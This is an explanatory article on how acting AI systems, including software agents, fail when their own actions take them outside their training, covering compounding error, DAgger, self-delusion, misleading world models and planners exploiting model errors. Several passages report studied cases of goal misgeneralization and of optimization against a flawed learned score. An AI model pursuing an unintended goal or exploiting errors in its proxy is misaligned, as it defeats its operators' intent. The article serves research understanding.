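# How AI systems fail when their own actions create conditions they were not trained on

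## How a system's own actions can take it outside its training

Engineers build machine learning systems from a large set of examples instead of hand-written rules. They adjust a system until it handles the examples well, then use it on new cases. The method relies on the new cases resembling the examples. For a program that labels photographs, they often do, since a label has no effect on the next photograph. But a system that acts can change the cases it meets next. A self-driving car that drifts toward the edge of the road gets a different view a second later, and a software agent (a language model that runs commands and edits files with little supervision) has to continue from whatever state its last command left the machine in. Such a system can be reliable in the conditions it was trained on and then fail because its own actions have produced different ones.

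### States, policies and world models

The *training distribution* is the range of situations a system encountered in training and how often each occurred. *Distribution shift* is a difference between those situations and the ones the system encounters in use. A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In modern systems, this rule is usually stored in the numerical settings of a neural network, where people can't read it directly.

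A *world model* is whatever a system uses, explicitly or implicitly, to represent the current state of its environment and predict what its actions will do. This definition is broad because researchers use the phrase for different things. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of over 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that computer vision specialists often mean a program that generates video, while specialists in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) mean a learned simulator in which an agent can try out actions before taking them. They describe the common core as predicting the next state from the current state and an action.

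A route planner that searches a stored map has an explicit world model. A network that turns camera images directly into steering angles has no component with that label, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a bare policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an algorithm can recover this model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although the model recovered from a randomizing agent is less accurate. Because the theorem infers an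 accurate model from good performance, it does not guarantee one for conditions in which the agent does not already perform well.

The states a system encounters depend on its own policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write d_π for the distribution of states that arises when a system follows policy π. They study imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Traditionally, the system trains on states produced by the expert's policy, but in use it encounters states produced by its own. The two distributions match only to the extent that the system acts as the expert did. For example, recordings of a careful driver contain almost no footage from the gravel shoulder, so a system trained on them has few examples to draw on if its own mistakes take it there. A score of 99%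 on the recordings measures how well the system copies the driver in situations the driver reached.

### Three routes out of familiar conditions

The simplest way for a system to take itself outside its training is to make a mistake. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a person's screen images and steering angles. The car drove off the road, even though a simple linear formula was adequate for the task and its error on new images from the person's driving was close to its error on the training images. At some point the program steered a little differently from the person, the car left the middle of the lane, and the screen showed a view that was rare in the recordings. The program was more likely to err on such a view, and the next error could take the car further from the middle.

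An action can also do exactly what its operators wanted and still change how the environment works. Suppose a software agent correctly moves a company's records to a new database, as instructed. A command that was harmless the day before may now have a different effect. The literature calls self-caused shift "auto-induced distributional shift", after the title of Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's 2020 paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The paper gives the example of a content recommender whose choices change a user's interests. The same user, in the same circumstances, now clicks on different things, so the recommender's earlier data no longer describe that user accurately.

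Other people and systems also adapt to what a system does. A collision alarm predicts a crash, the driver brakes, and the crash does not happen. Krueger and colleagues use this example to argue that self-caused shift can be welcome, since the alarm is meant to prevent the crashes it predicts. The shift is less welcome when a spammer rewrites messages to get past a filter. The spammer is responding to the filter's policy, so if the policy changes, the spammer will change the messages again.

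These routes overlap. A user whose tastes change is both part of the environment and a person who reacts, and a theorist can always treat a changed rule as part of the state by describing the state more fully ("the database after the move"). The distinction still helps in deciding what a remedy would need. The car on the shoulder still steers as it did on the road, so recordings from the shoulder would help. After the database move, old recordings are misleading. Last month's spam becomes outdated because the filter learned from it.

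Distribution shift often happens independently of the system's actions. Krueger and colleagues mention a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. The predictor has no effect on the snow, and engineers can collect winter data without running it. But when a system causes the shift itself, the conditions depend on its policy, so retraining on those conditions changes the policy and can change the conditions again.

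Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and headed for the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes the general case, in which the system keeps the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits some other goal. Langosco and colleagues separately counted the runs in which the agent died or got stuck, which are closer to the failure discussed here, where a system no longer correctly predicts what its actions will do.

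Incompetent behaviour and goal misgeneralization call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of each action's consequences would probably reduce incompetent behaviour but could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system would plan more skilfully toward the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may be the more dangerous of the two because incompetence can cause only accidents. The difference in danger depends on how large an accident the system can cause.

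### How one error in a hundred becomes eight

*Compounding error* is the growth of error when one mistake leads to situations in which further mistakes are more likely. To see how large this growth can be, suppose a system errs 1% of the time in familiar states and 90% of the time in unfamiliar ones. Each error leaves it in an unfamiliar state, and each correct step leaves it in a familiar one. It starts in a familiar state and takes 100 steps.

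Let e(t) be the probability of an error at step t, so that e(1) = 0.01. An error at the next step can come about in two ways. With probability 1 − e(t) the last step was correct, the system is on familiar ground, and it errs with probability 0.01. With probability e(t) the last step was itself an error, and the system errs again with probability 0.9. Adding the two gives

e(t+1) = 0.01 × (1 − e(t)) + 0.9 × e(t) = 0.01 + 0.89 e(t).

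The error rate climbs from 1% at the first step to 1.9% at the second, 6.3% at the tenth and 8.2% at the twentieth, then levels off at about 9.1% (0.01/0.11). Over 100 steps, the system makes about 8.4 errors on average, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%.

The average doesn't show how unevenly errors are spread across runs. The chance of 100 steps without an error is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. This is the same whether or not errors compound, because a run without errors stays within the conditions the system was trained on. All the extra errors occur in runs with at least one slip, and each slip leads to nine more errors on average if the run lasts long enough. A tester who counted only flawless runs could not distinguish this system from one with independent errors.

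The total is also most sensitive to the error rate in unfamiliar states, which ordinary tests do not measure. Halving the error rate in familiar states, from 1% to 0.5%, reduces the 8.4 errors to 4.4. Halving the rate in unfamiliar states, from 90% to 45%, reduces them to 1.8. If the system never recovered, it would make about 37 errors. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that in such cases the total can grow with the square of the number of steps. Real systems have more than two kinds of state, and one correct turn of the wheel seldom brings a car all the way back from the shoulder. The 90% is an assumption, and finding a given system's actual rate requires testing it in unfamiliar states.

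### Why accurate prediction can hide a wrong world model

A system's predictions can be nearly always right even when its picture of the world is not, so checking them in advance is not enough to show that the picture is accurate. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. In a version of the game Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, play continues until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two different situations can permit the same moves for many turns before the difference between them shows.

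In their main experiment, they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and the compass direction of every move. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after street distances were altered to imitate traffic, and some from random walks. All of them did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted next turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

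In a harder test, Vafa and colleagues checked whether each model allowed the same continuations for two rides that had reached the same corner by different routes and had the same destination. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. For a practical test, the researchers introduced detours. At each turn, with some fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a valid way to the destination. The share of valid rides fell as follows.

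| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In the 1% column, a single legal but unplanned turn seems to have usually been enough to ruin the ride. The shortest routes in the training data averaged roughly 40 moves, so if the test rides were of similar length, only about a third of them would have met any detour, and about a third failed. The researchers supplied these detours, so strictly speaking the shift came from outside, but a legal wrong turn is about the mildest result a system's own mistake could have. The random-walk model held up far better. Its training had included many kinds of pointless turns, and also many more routes (91 million against 2.9 million). The number of routes is unlikely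 to be the full explanation, since the model with altered distances had 31 million routes and did no better than the shortest-route model.

When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's output, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets, and they concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) showed that this was only partly right for the random-walk model, because the network's internal activity contained a faithful map. The researchers could read off the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and when they edited the encoded position, the next move usually changed to suit the new place. The errors arise in how the network tracks its position. The representations of thousands of intersections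 overlap, and when the signal for the current position weakens, the signal for another intersection can take over and cause an illegal turn. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

The signal weakens most sharply when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Such states made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the states in the test. This is partly because the testers chose destinations much farther away than those in training. The model also wanders, as the walks it learned from did, which helps explain why it is still far from the destination after so many moves.

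The shortest-route models contain no comparable map. Beckmann and colleagues could reach the same accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections in these models, or 17.1% in the version with altered distances. A model can therefore go wrong in at least two ways. Its map can be bad, or its map can be good but its estimate of the current location wrong. Both are faults of the world model in the sense used here, which covers the current state as well as the rules for how it changes. Testing next turns on ordinary routes would not have caught either fault.

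In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. Such accuracy does not require knowledge of gravity. Kepler predicted orbits very well from the geometric rule that planets move in ellipses, and Newton's later law of force explained the ellipses and applied to much else. To test whether the network had learned something more like Kepler's rule or Newton's law, the researchers trained it further to predict the strength of gravity, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison method given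 the true masses and positions recovered the correct law every time, so the task was fair.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to design choices. The 2025 model cut each axis of space into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training to keep small prediction errors from compounding. Their transformers then learned a coherent model, but which one depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100, the network encoded the dimensions of an ellipse, while with only two it encoded the force almost exactly. The network that fitted ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions, so anyone choosing between the two on accuracy would have picked the one that represented the mechanism less well.

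That choice does no harm for planets, which do not act. But a spacecraft that fires its engine moves onto a new orbit, so a system that extrapolates from the old ellipse will be wrong as soon as it acts. Liu and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that only a model of the underlying mechanism will carry over to situations far outside training. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) also says, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, that a world model should predict how the environment changes under intervention. The team adds that the most important events, such as rare faults, may never appear in a fixed training dataset.

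Researchers who accept all of this can still disagree about where the failure starts and how much of it will remain after engineers have done their best. One view is that the failure comes from learning by observation, and that practice fixes it. Another is that it comes from planning, which can exploit errors in a world model by selecting plans that look good only because of those errors. A third is that powerful actions create conditions no safe test can reproduce, so a system cannot get the practice it most needs. A fourth is that the failure comes from interactions between automated systems, which push one another into conditions unfamiliar to all of them.

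## The view that the failure comes from learning by observation and that practice cures it

On this view, AI systems that act fail because engineers usually train them on recordings of someone else's decisions, which leave out the states that the system's own mistakes lead to. A system trained this way can also treat its own actions as though a better-informed expert had chosen them. On-policy training, in which the system learns from situations that its own actions produced, would supply what is missing, but a larger network or more recordings of the same kind would not.

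### How a score of 99% can go with a hundred errors

Ross and Bagnell calculated how much harm missing examples can do. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the car is off the road. A learner copies an expert and picks the wrong action at an average rate of ε in states taken from the expert's own runs. When the learner performs the task itself, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as εT².

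1. Let e_t be the learner's chance of a wrong action at step t when the expert has chosen all the earlier actions. These chances average ε, so over the T steps they add up to εT.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner is where the expert would have been. Its chance of making that first mistake at step t is therefore at most e_t, and its chance of having made one by any given step is at most εT.
3. After the first mistake, the learner may be in states that the recordings don't cover. Nothing in its training limits its errors there, so in the worst case every remaining step costs 1.
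4. The extra cost at any one step is then at most εT, and over T steps it is at most T × εT = εT².

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 errors, so every step can go wrong. If errors did not compound, the expected number would be εT, or 1.

A learner can reach even this pessimistic bound. Suppose it always gets the first step wrong but copies the expert perfectly in every later state on the recordings. If each recording has 100 steps, it scores 99%. In use, it goes wrong at once and may never return to a state it knows. A learner with a 1% chance of error at each recorded step also scores about 99%, so a tester can't distinguish the two by score. In use, though, the second learner makes far fewer errors on average, even if it never recovers from its first.

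### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

Ross and colleagues responded with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first performs the task, and the engineers train a policy on the recordings. The policy then performs the task while the expert labels every state it reaches with the right action, but the policy's own action takes effect. The engineers add these labelled states to the recordings, train a new policy on all the data so far, and repeat. At the end, they keep the policy that did best in validation. Early policies make mistakes that can lead to states a better policy would never visit, so the expert may also take control at a random share of the steps, which shrinks toward zero over the rounds.

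Practice of this kind removes the T² only if the expert could repair the learner's mistakes. The new bound depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It comes from comparing a series of runs, in which the expert takes every step of the first, the learner takes the first step of the second, the first two steps of the third, and so on until the learner takes all T. Each time the learner takes over another step, the cost stays the same if it chooses as the expert would have, and otherwise rises by at most u. With an average error rate of ε, the T handovers add at most uεT. For a driver who can undo any wobble at a cost of 3, the bound is 3 instead of 100. If a single wrong action can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound goes back to εT².

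The ε in this second bound is the learner's error rate in the states it reaches itself, which ordinary imitation never measures and DAgger is designed to lower. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies does nearly as well in the states it reaches as the best single policy could have done on all the data collected. The guarantee is therefore weak if even the best policy that this kind of learner can represent does poorly on that data.

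One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. More laps from a human driver did not help a learner that only copied the driver, because the laps were nearly all alike and taught it little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. Another test used Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of getting loose. Learners that trained on their own play also got stuck at first, but the expert supplied the right action for those positions and they learned to get out.

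DAgger helped less in a handwriting task, where a learner's guess about one letter affected only a small part of the input for the next. It raised the share of letters identified correctly from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### When a model mistakes its own actions for evidence

A learner that copied the expert perfectly would not need DAgger, but it could still fail if the expert knew something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many recordings that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize, which is a perfect prediction about the expert.

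Now let the model choose. It picks a box at random, as the expert seemed to, and then predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. With θ for the location of the prize and a for the chosen box, the model has computed

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1,

because in its data the location always matches the choice. But the model's own choice had no connection with the location. The correct calculation leaves the location at 50–50:

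P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2.

The notation do(a) marks an *intervention*, an action that someone takes rather than observes. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a farmer's lawn sprinkler that usually runs at certain times of year. Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence about the season, and so about rain, but turning it on by hand is not. Ortega and colleagues call a model's mistake of treating its own actions as observations *self-delusion*.

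The delusion can grow over a longer task. Ortega and colleagues simulated an imitator playing five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model knew the best machine and chose it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But the imitator also counts its own choice as an expert's choice, which multiplies the same odds by six (0.6/0.1), so the odds double overall despite the loss.

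In the three runs the researchers show, the imitator settled on the best machine once and on a wrong one twice. In the worst run, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When the researchers treated past choices as interventions, the imitator tried several machines and, in all three runs, mostly played the best one by the end.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who has private information and so buys only before a rise and sells only before a fall. A model that learns from these trades but doesn't have the information will expect every trade to make a profit, even though it guesses right only half the time. The paper suggests that language models do something similar when they invent facts. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell", then treat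 the name as if someone who knew the author had written it. This is related to self-conditioning, the tendency of a language model to make more mistakes after its own earlier ones.

More recordings do not help. If the model opens a different box from the expert in a recording, that recording can't show what would have happened next. Other recordings may begin with the model's choice, but they come from experts who had a reason for it. Ortega and colleagues describe learning to act from such recordings alone as an open problem. The effect is negligible when the observations reveal the hidden fact, for example if the box with the prize has a visible label.

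Their remedy resembles DAgger. The learner acts, an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done, and the learner's training score depends on the probability it had given to that action. They also warn that practice makes matters worse if a language model's output goes back into its training data as though it were ordinary text, because the model then only confirms its own delusions. The learner needs to find out what its actions led to, or what an expert would have done instead.

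### Playing as if a weaker player will finish the game

Douglas and colleagues also identify a fault they call *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which a model chooses its next action as if someone less competent will make its later moves. This can arise when engineers turn a predictive model into an agent by asking it which action a *successful* player would take next. In the paper's example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 1/2, and every other sequence loses.

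The best strategy is obviously to play three diamonds. But suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. All eight sequences are equally likely. One of the four that start with a diamond wins, which contributes 1/8 to the total chance of winning. The four that start with a heart each win half the time, which contributes 4/8 × 1/2 = 2/8. The total is 3/8, so among winners

P(diamond first | win) = (1/8)/(3/8) = 1/3 and P(heart first | win) = (2/8)/(3/8) = 2/3.

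The agent therefore opens with a heart two times out of three. If it opens with a diamond, it then plays perfectly, because every winner who opened that way did. Avoiding diamonds is right for the random players but wrong for the agent. A better predictor would compute the same 1/3 and 2/3, because these are the correct answers to the question.

Douglas and colleagues study a process in which the model repeatedly plays and is retrained on the games it wins, so each round changes the data for the next. In this game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, because diamond openings now always win and heart openings win half the time.

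| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked for a winner's move | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

They prove that the process converges on an optimal policy if the original players had some chance of taking every action in every state. Predictor-policy incoherence shrinks with retraining and vanishes only in the limit. Self-delusion disappears once the model trains on the results of its own actions. The imitation trader, for example, would learn that half its purchases lose money.

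Practice can correct a model's expectations, but the model would still have to guess the information it lacks. Douglas and colleagues tested a small model on a padlock with 15 switches, where ten settings of the code were always the same and five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, but the model did not. Retraining on the model's own attempts reduced a measure of its delusion about whether the lock would open from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

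When a model asked to win at tic-tac-toe moved first, two rounds of retraining raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83. The measure of incoherence fell after the first round but rose after the second, to slightly above its starting value. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees improvement in that measure only in the limit, but it makes the higher score weak evidence that incoherence caused the earlier, lower one.

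### Is imitation without practice really so bad?

Theorists have since disputed the quadratic bound. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that the problem owes much to how engineers train and how theorists count errors. The derivation above limits the chance that a run goes wrong by adding up the error rates of all the steps. Foster and colleagues work directly with that chance, ρ. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. The extra cost is then at most ρT, and the main question is how many recordings it takes to make ρ small.

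The logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models, penalises a learner more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Added up over a run, it measures how probable the learner made the whole run, so training fits complete runs and not only isolated steps. Foster and colleagues prove that, with this loss, ρ falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. If the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all modern systems do, the length of the task does not affect this rate, so the extra cost grows with T and not with T². They also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on this in general, even if the learner can practise with an expert at hand.

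This is a serious objection to the view that practice is the cure. If the theorem's conditions always held, engineers could often do as well by collecting more recordings. But the theorem assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and that the expert acts on information the learner can see, which rules out the examples of the prize and the frog. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of T. A bound of ρT also may not be small, since ρ is 63% over 100 steps for a learner with a steady 1% error rate.

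Foster and colleagues found that systems trained to imitate a simulated walking robot and an Atari player did no worse on longer tasks, although the results for language generation were less clear. They still expect practice to help in real applications, for reasons current theory is too coarse to capture.

For robots, imitation can be much worse than the quadratic bound. A learner that chooses among buttons or words can match the expert exactly most of the time, but one that chooses a steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that in some such systems the learner's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with T. This can happen even if the expert's policy is smooth and the system is stable, so that small disturbances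 die out on their own. The proof uses two systems that the recordings don't let the learner tell apart. The policy that keeps one steady does not work for the other, and a learner that imitates well enough will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of a system built to show this effect, sending no control signal eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

The result applies to any training method that uses only the expert's recordings and produces a smooth policy without elaborate randomness. Engineers can avoid it without having the robot practice. They can have the robot commit to several actions before it looks again, or use diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise. Plain imitation also works if the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the possible states, a remedy similar to the random walks that made the Manhattan taxi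 models more robust. The learner needs experience of states off the usual path, and its own practice is only one way to get it.

### Practice for software agents

Until recently, most of the evidence came from games and robots. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked for the same drift in language models that fix software bugs. The student models had learned by copying Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic. The researchers ran the students and Claude 50 times each on ten problems, converted the history of each run at every turn into a list of numbers, and measured how far the students' histories were from Claude's. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30 and then kept growing.

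To correct the drift, they let a student start each task and had the expert take over at a random turn. They kept the runs that passed the software's tests and trained the student only on the expert's part. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. A student with 32 billion parameters initially scored 31.2%. Training on another 3,000 expert runs raised the score to 36.0%. As the practice view predicts, a mix of 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs did better with fewer runs, raising it to 39.0%.

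When Lauffer and colleagues trained the larger student on its own successful runs, without correction, its performance fell severely. Even including the student's part of the corrected runs in the training data cancelled nearly all the benefit, leaving it at 31.8%, compared with 40.0% for the best mixture. These results need not contradict the theorem of Douglas and colleagues, who also studied learning from one's own successful runs, because the theorem treats those runs as a perfect sample and covers only the final result. In practice, a student sometimes reads the same file repeatedly and still passes the tests, so training reinforces the repetition along with the solution. For a smaller student, leaving such runs in the data reduced the success rate on another set of issues from 17% to 11%.

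Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. At each turn, they randomly chose whether the student or a stronger teacher would act, and they reduced the teacher's share of turns as training went on. The teacher also supplied the correct action at every turn. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that two students solved after different kinds of training.

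| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student's own runs, with the teacher's word-by-word probabilities | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

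DAgger did best for both students, but plain imitation accounts for over 70% of DAgger's gain over the starting model. Reinforcement learning did poorly, but this is weak evidence about the method in general because it used only 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for the others.

In a separate measurement that bears more directly on the mechanism, Li and colleagues compared each student's choices with the teacher's in states the student had reached itself. With imitation, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10, but further training made the student less like the teacher again, and the difference rose to about 0.126. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

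Other developers have adopted the idea. *LLM4Cov* (2026), which trains agents to write test programs, collects data in stages so that the data match the student as it changes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the method in the fourth row of the table. The title of one paper it cites, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, also fairly describes what happened with the padlock.

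All these students were small models that had a much stronger model to correct them. A company training the world's strongest model has no such teacher. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts, or the same model given hints or more computing time, could fill the role. It is uncertain whether these substitutes would work as well, because their corrections have to be right in the odd situations that the student's own actions create.

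### Where practice runs out

The more basic objection is that practice covers only states a system can visit safely and repeatedly. In the racing game, the kart went back to the middle of the track after every fall. The software agents worked on isolated copies of code, with tests that showed whether a repair had worked. Damage to a company's live database can't be undone so easily, and often no test would catch it.

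Defenders of practice can reasonably reply that the learner can train in a simulator or on a copy of the real system. DAgger also allows the expert to take control for most of the early steps, which reduces the learner's exposure to its worst mistakes. And the learner doesn't have to practice in every possible state if what it learns in one carries over to similar ones. These measures may be enough for driving, games and much of software work. But a simulator is a model of the world and can be wrong, so relying on one shifts part of the burden to making it accurate.

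DAgger's guarantee also requires that the right action in a given state stay the same, because the method pools labels from every round. It therefore suits the car on the shoulder, but not the database move or the spammer's rewritten messages, which make old labels misleading.

The recovery condition matters most where mistakes do the most harm. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u is as large as T, and the guarantee for practice is no better than the εT² bound for imitation. Such an action is also the hardest to practise, and some conditions cannot be rehearsed at all because the system would have to change the world to create them.

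## The view that planning seeks out the errors in a world model

A learner that copies an expert runs into its weak spots by accident, but a planner's search can lead it straight to them. The planner uses a world model to predict the results of many possible plans, then carries out the plan with the best prediction. That plan may rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it. *Model exploitation* is a planner's tendency to choose plans that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. On this view, a model can be accurate about nearly every plan and still guide a system badly, because the planner acts on the few plans the model rates highest, which may be the ones it overrates.

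### Why the winning plan is usually overrated

Suppose a planner compares N plans. Plan i has true value v_i, which the model estimates as X_i = v_i + ε_i. Each error ε_i has mean zero, so the model is not biased for or against any plan.

1. Let v* be the worth of the best plan. The highest of the N estimates is at least as high as the estimate for this plan.
2. The estimate for the best plan equals v* on average. The highest estimate therefore averages at least v*, or E[max X_i] ≥ max v_i.
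3. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate. Whichever plan that is, it can't really be worth more than v*.

On average, then, the chosen plan's estimated worth is at least v*, and its real worth is at most v*. For example, if every plan is really worth 0 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan's estimated worth averages about 1.5 when the planner compares 10 plans and about 3.2 when it compares 1,000. Smith and Winkler described this effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse, and *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, applies it to planners that use learned models.

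By itself, the curse leads to disappointment but not to worse choices. If the real worth of the plans also varies, with the same spread as the errors, then on average half of the chosen plan's estimated worth is real. The best-looking of 10 plans is worth about 1.1 and the best-looking of 1,000 about 2.3, so the longer search still finds a better plan. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same steady improvement for independent normal errors. But when its experiments optimized language models against a learned score, the quality that the score was meant to measure rose at first and then fell, and errors of this simple kind can't explain the fall.

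### How a larger search can make the result worse

The result changes if the model is accurate about some plans but not others. Suppose 99% of the available plans are familiar from the training data. Each is worth 0, and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 1% are novel. Each is worth −1, and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of 1. The lower value assumes that most untried ways of doing a job are worse than the usual way. The model is still unbiased about every plan.

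| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is novel | How much it seems to be worth | What it is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 0.67 | −0.62 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.51 | −1.00 |

A planner that chose at random would lose only 0.01 on average. Among 1,000 plans, only ten are novel, but the largest overestimate among those ten is often enough to rank a novel plan above the 990 familiar ones, whose estimates are accurate. As the planner searches more plans, the estimated value of the one it chooses rises while its actual value falls. The planner loses value only because novel plans are assumed to be worse. If they were worth as much as familiar ones, it would still choose them too often but would lose nothing by it.

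Planners easily reach plans of this kind. World models typically train on recordings of experts. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that a planner, however, selects actions only to improve the predicted result, whether or not they resemble what the experts did. Small errors also accumulate as the planner feeds each prediction into the next.

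This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people rely on it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. In *regressional Goodhart*, a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as height is with skill at basketball, so selecting on the proxy selects partly for noise. The optimizer's curse works this way. In *extremal Goodhart*, strong selection pushes the choice outside the range in which the correlation held. For example, the tallest person alive might have a growth disorder that makes running difficult. For a planner, the proxy is the predicted result, and the correlation holds in situations covered by the training data.

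*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether overoptimizing a proxy is useless or harmful depends on how often very large errors occur. Harm is a particular danger when the errors have a long tail, meaning that huge errors are not especially rare. The analysis assumes that the errors are independent of the true goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that the kind of effect stays the same as long as neither the goal nor the errors have a long tail.

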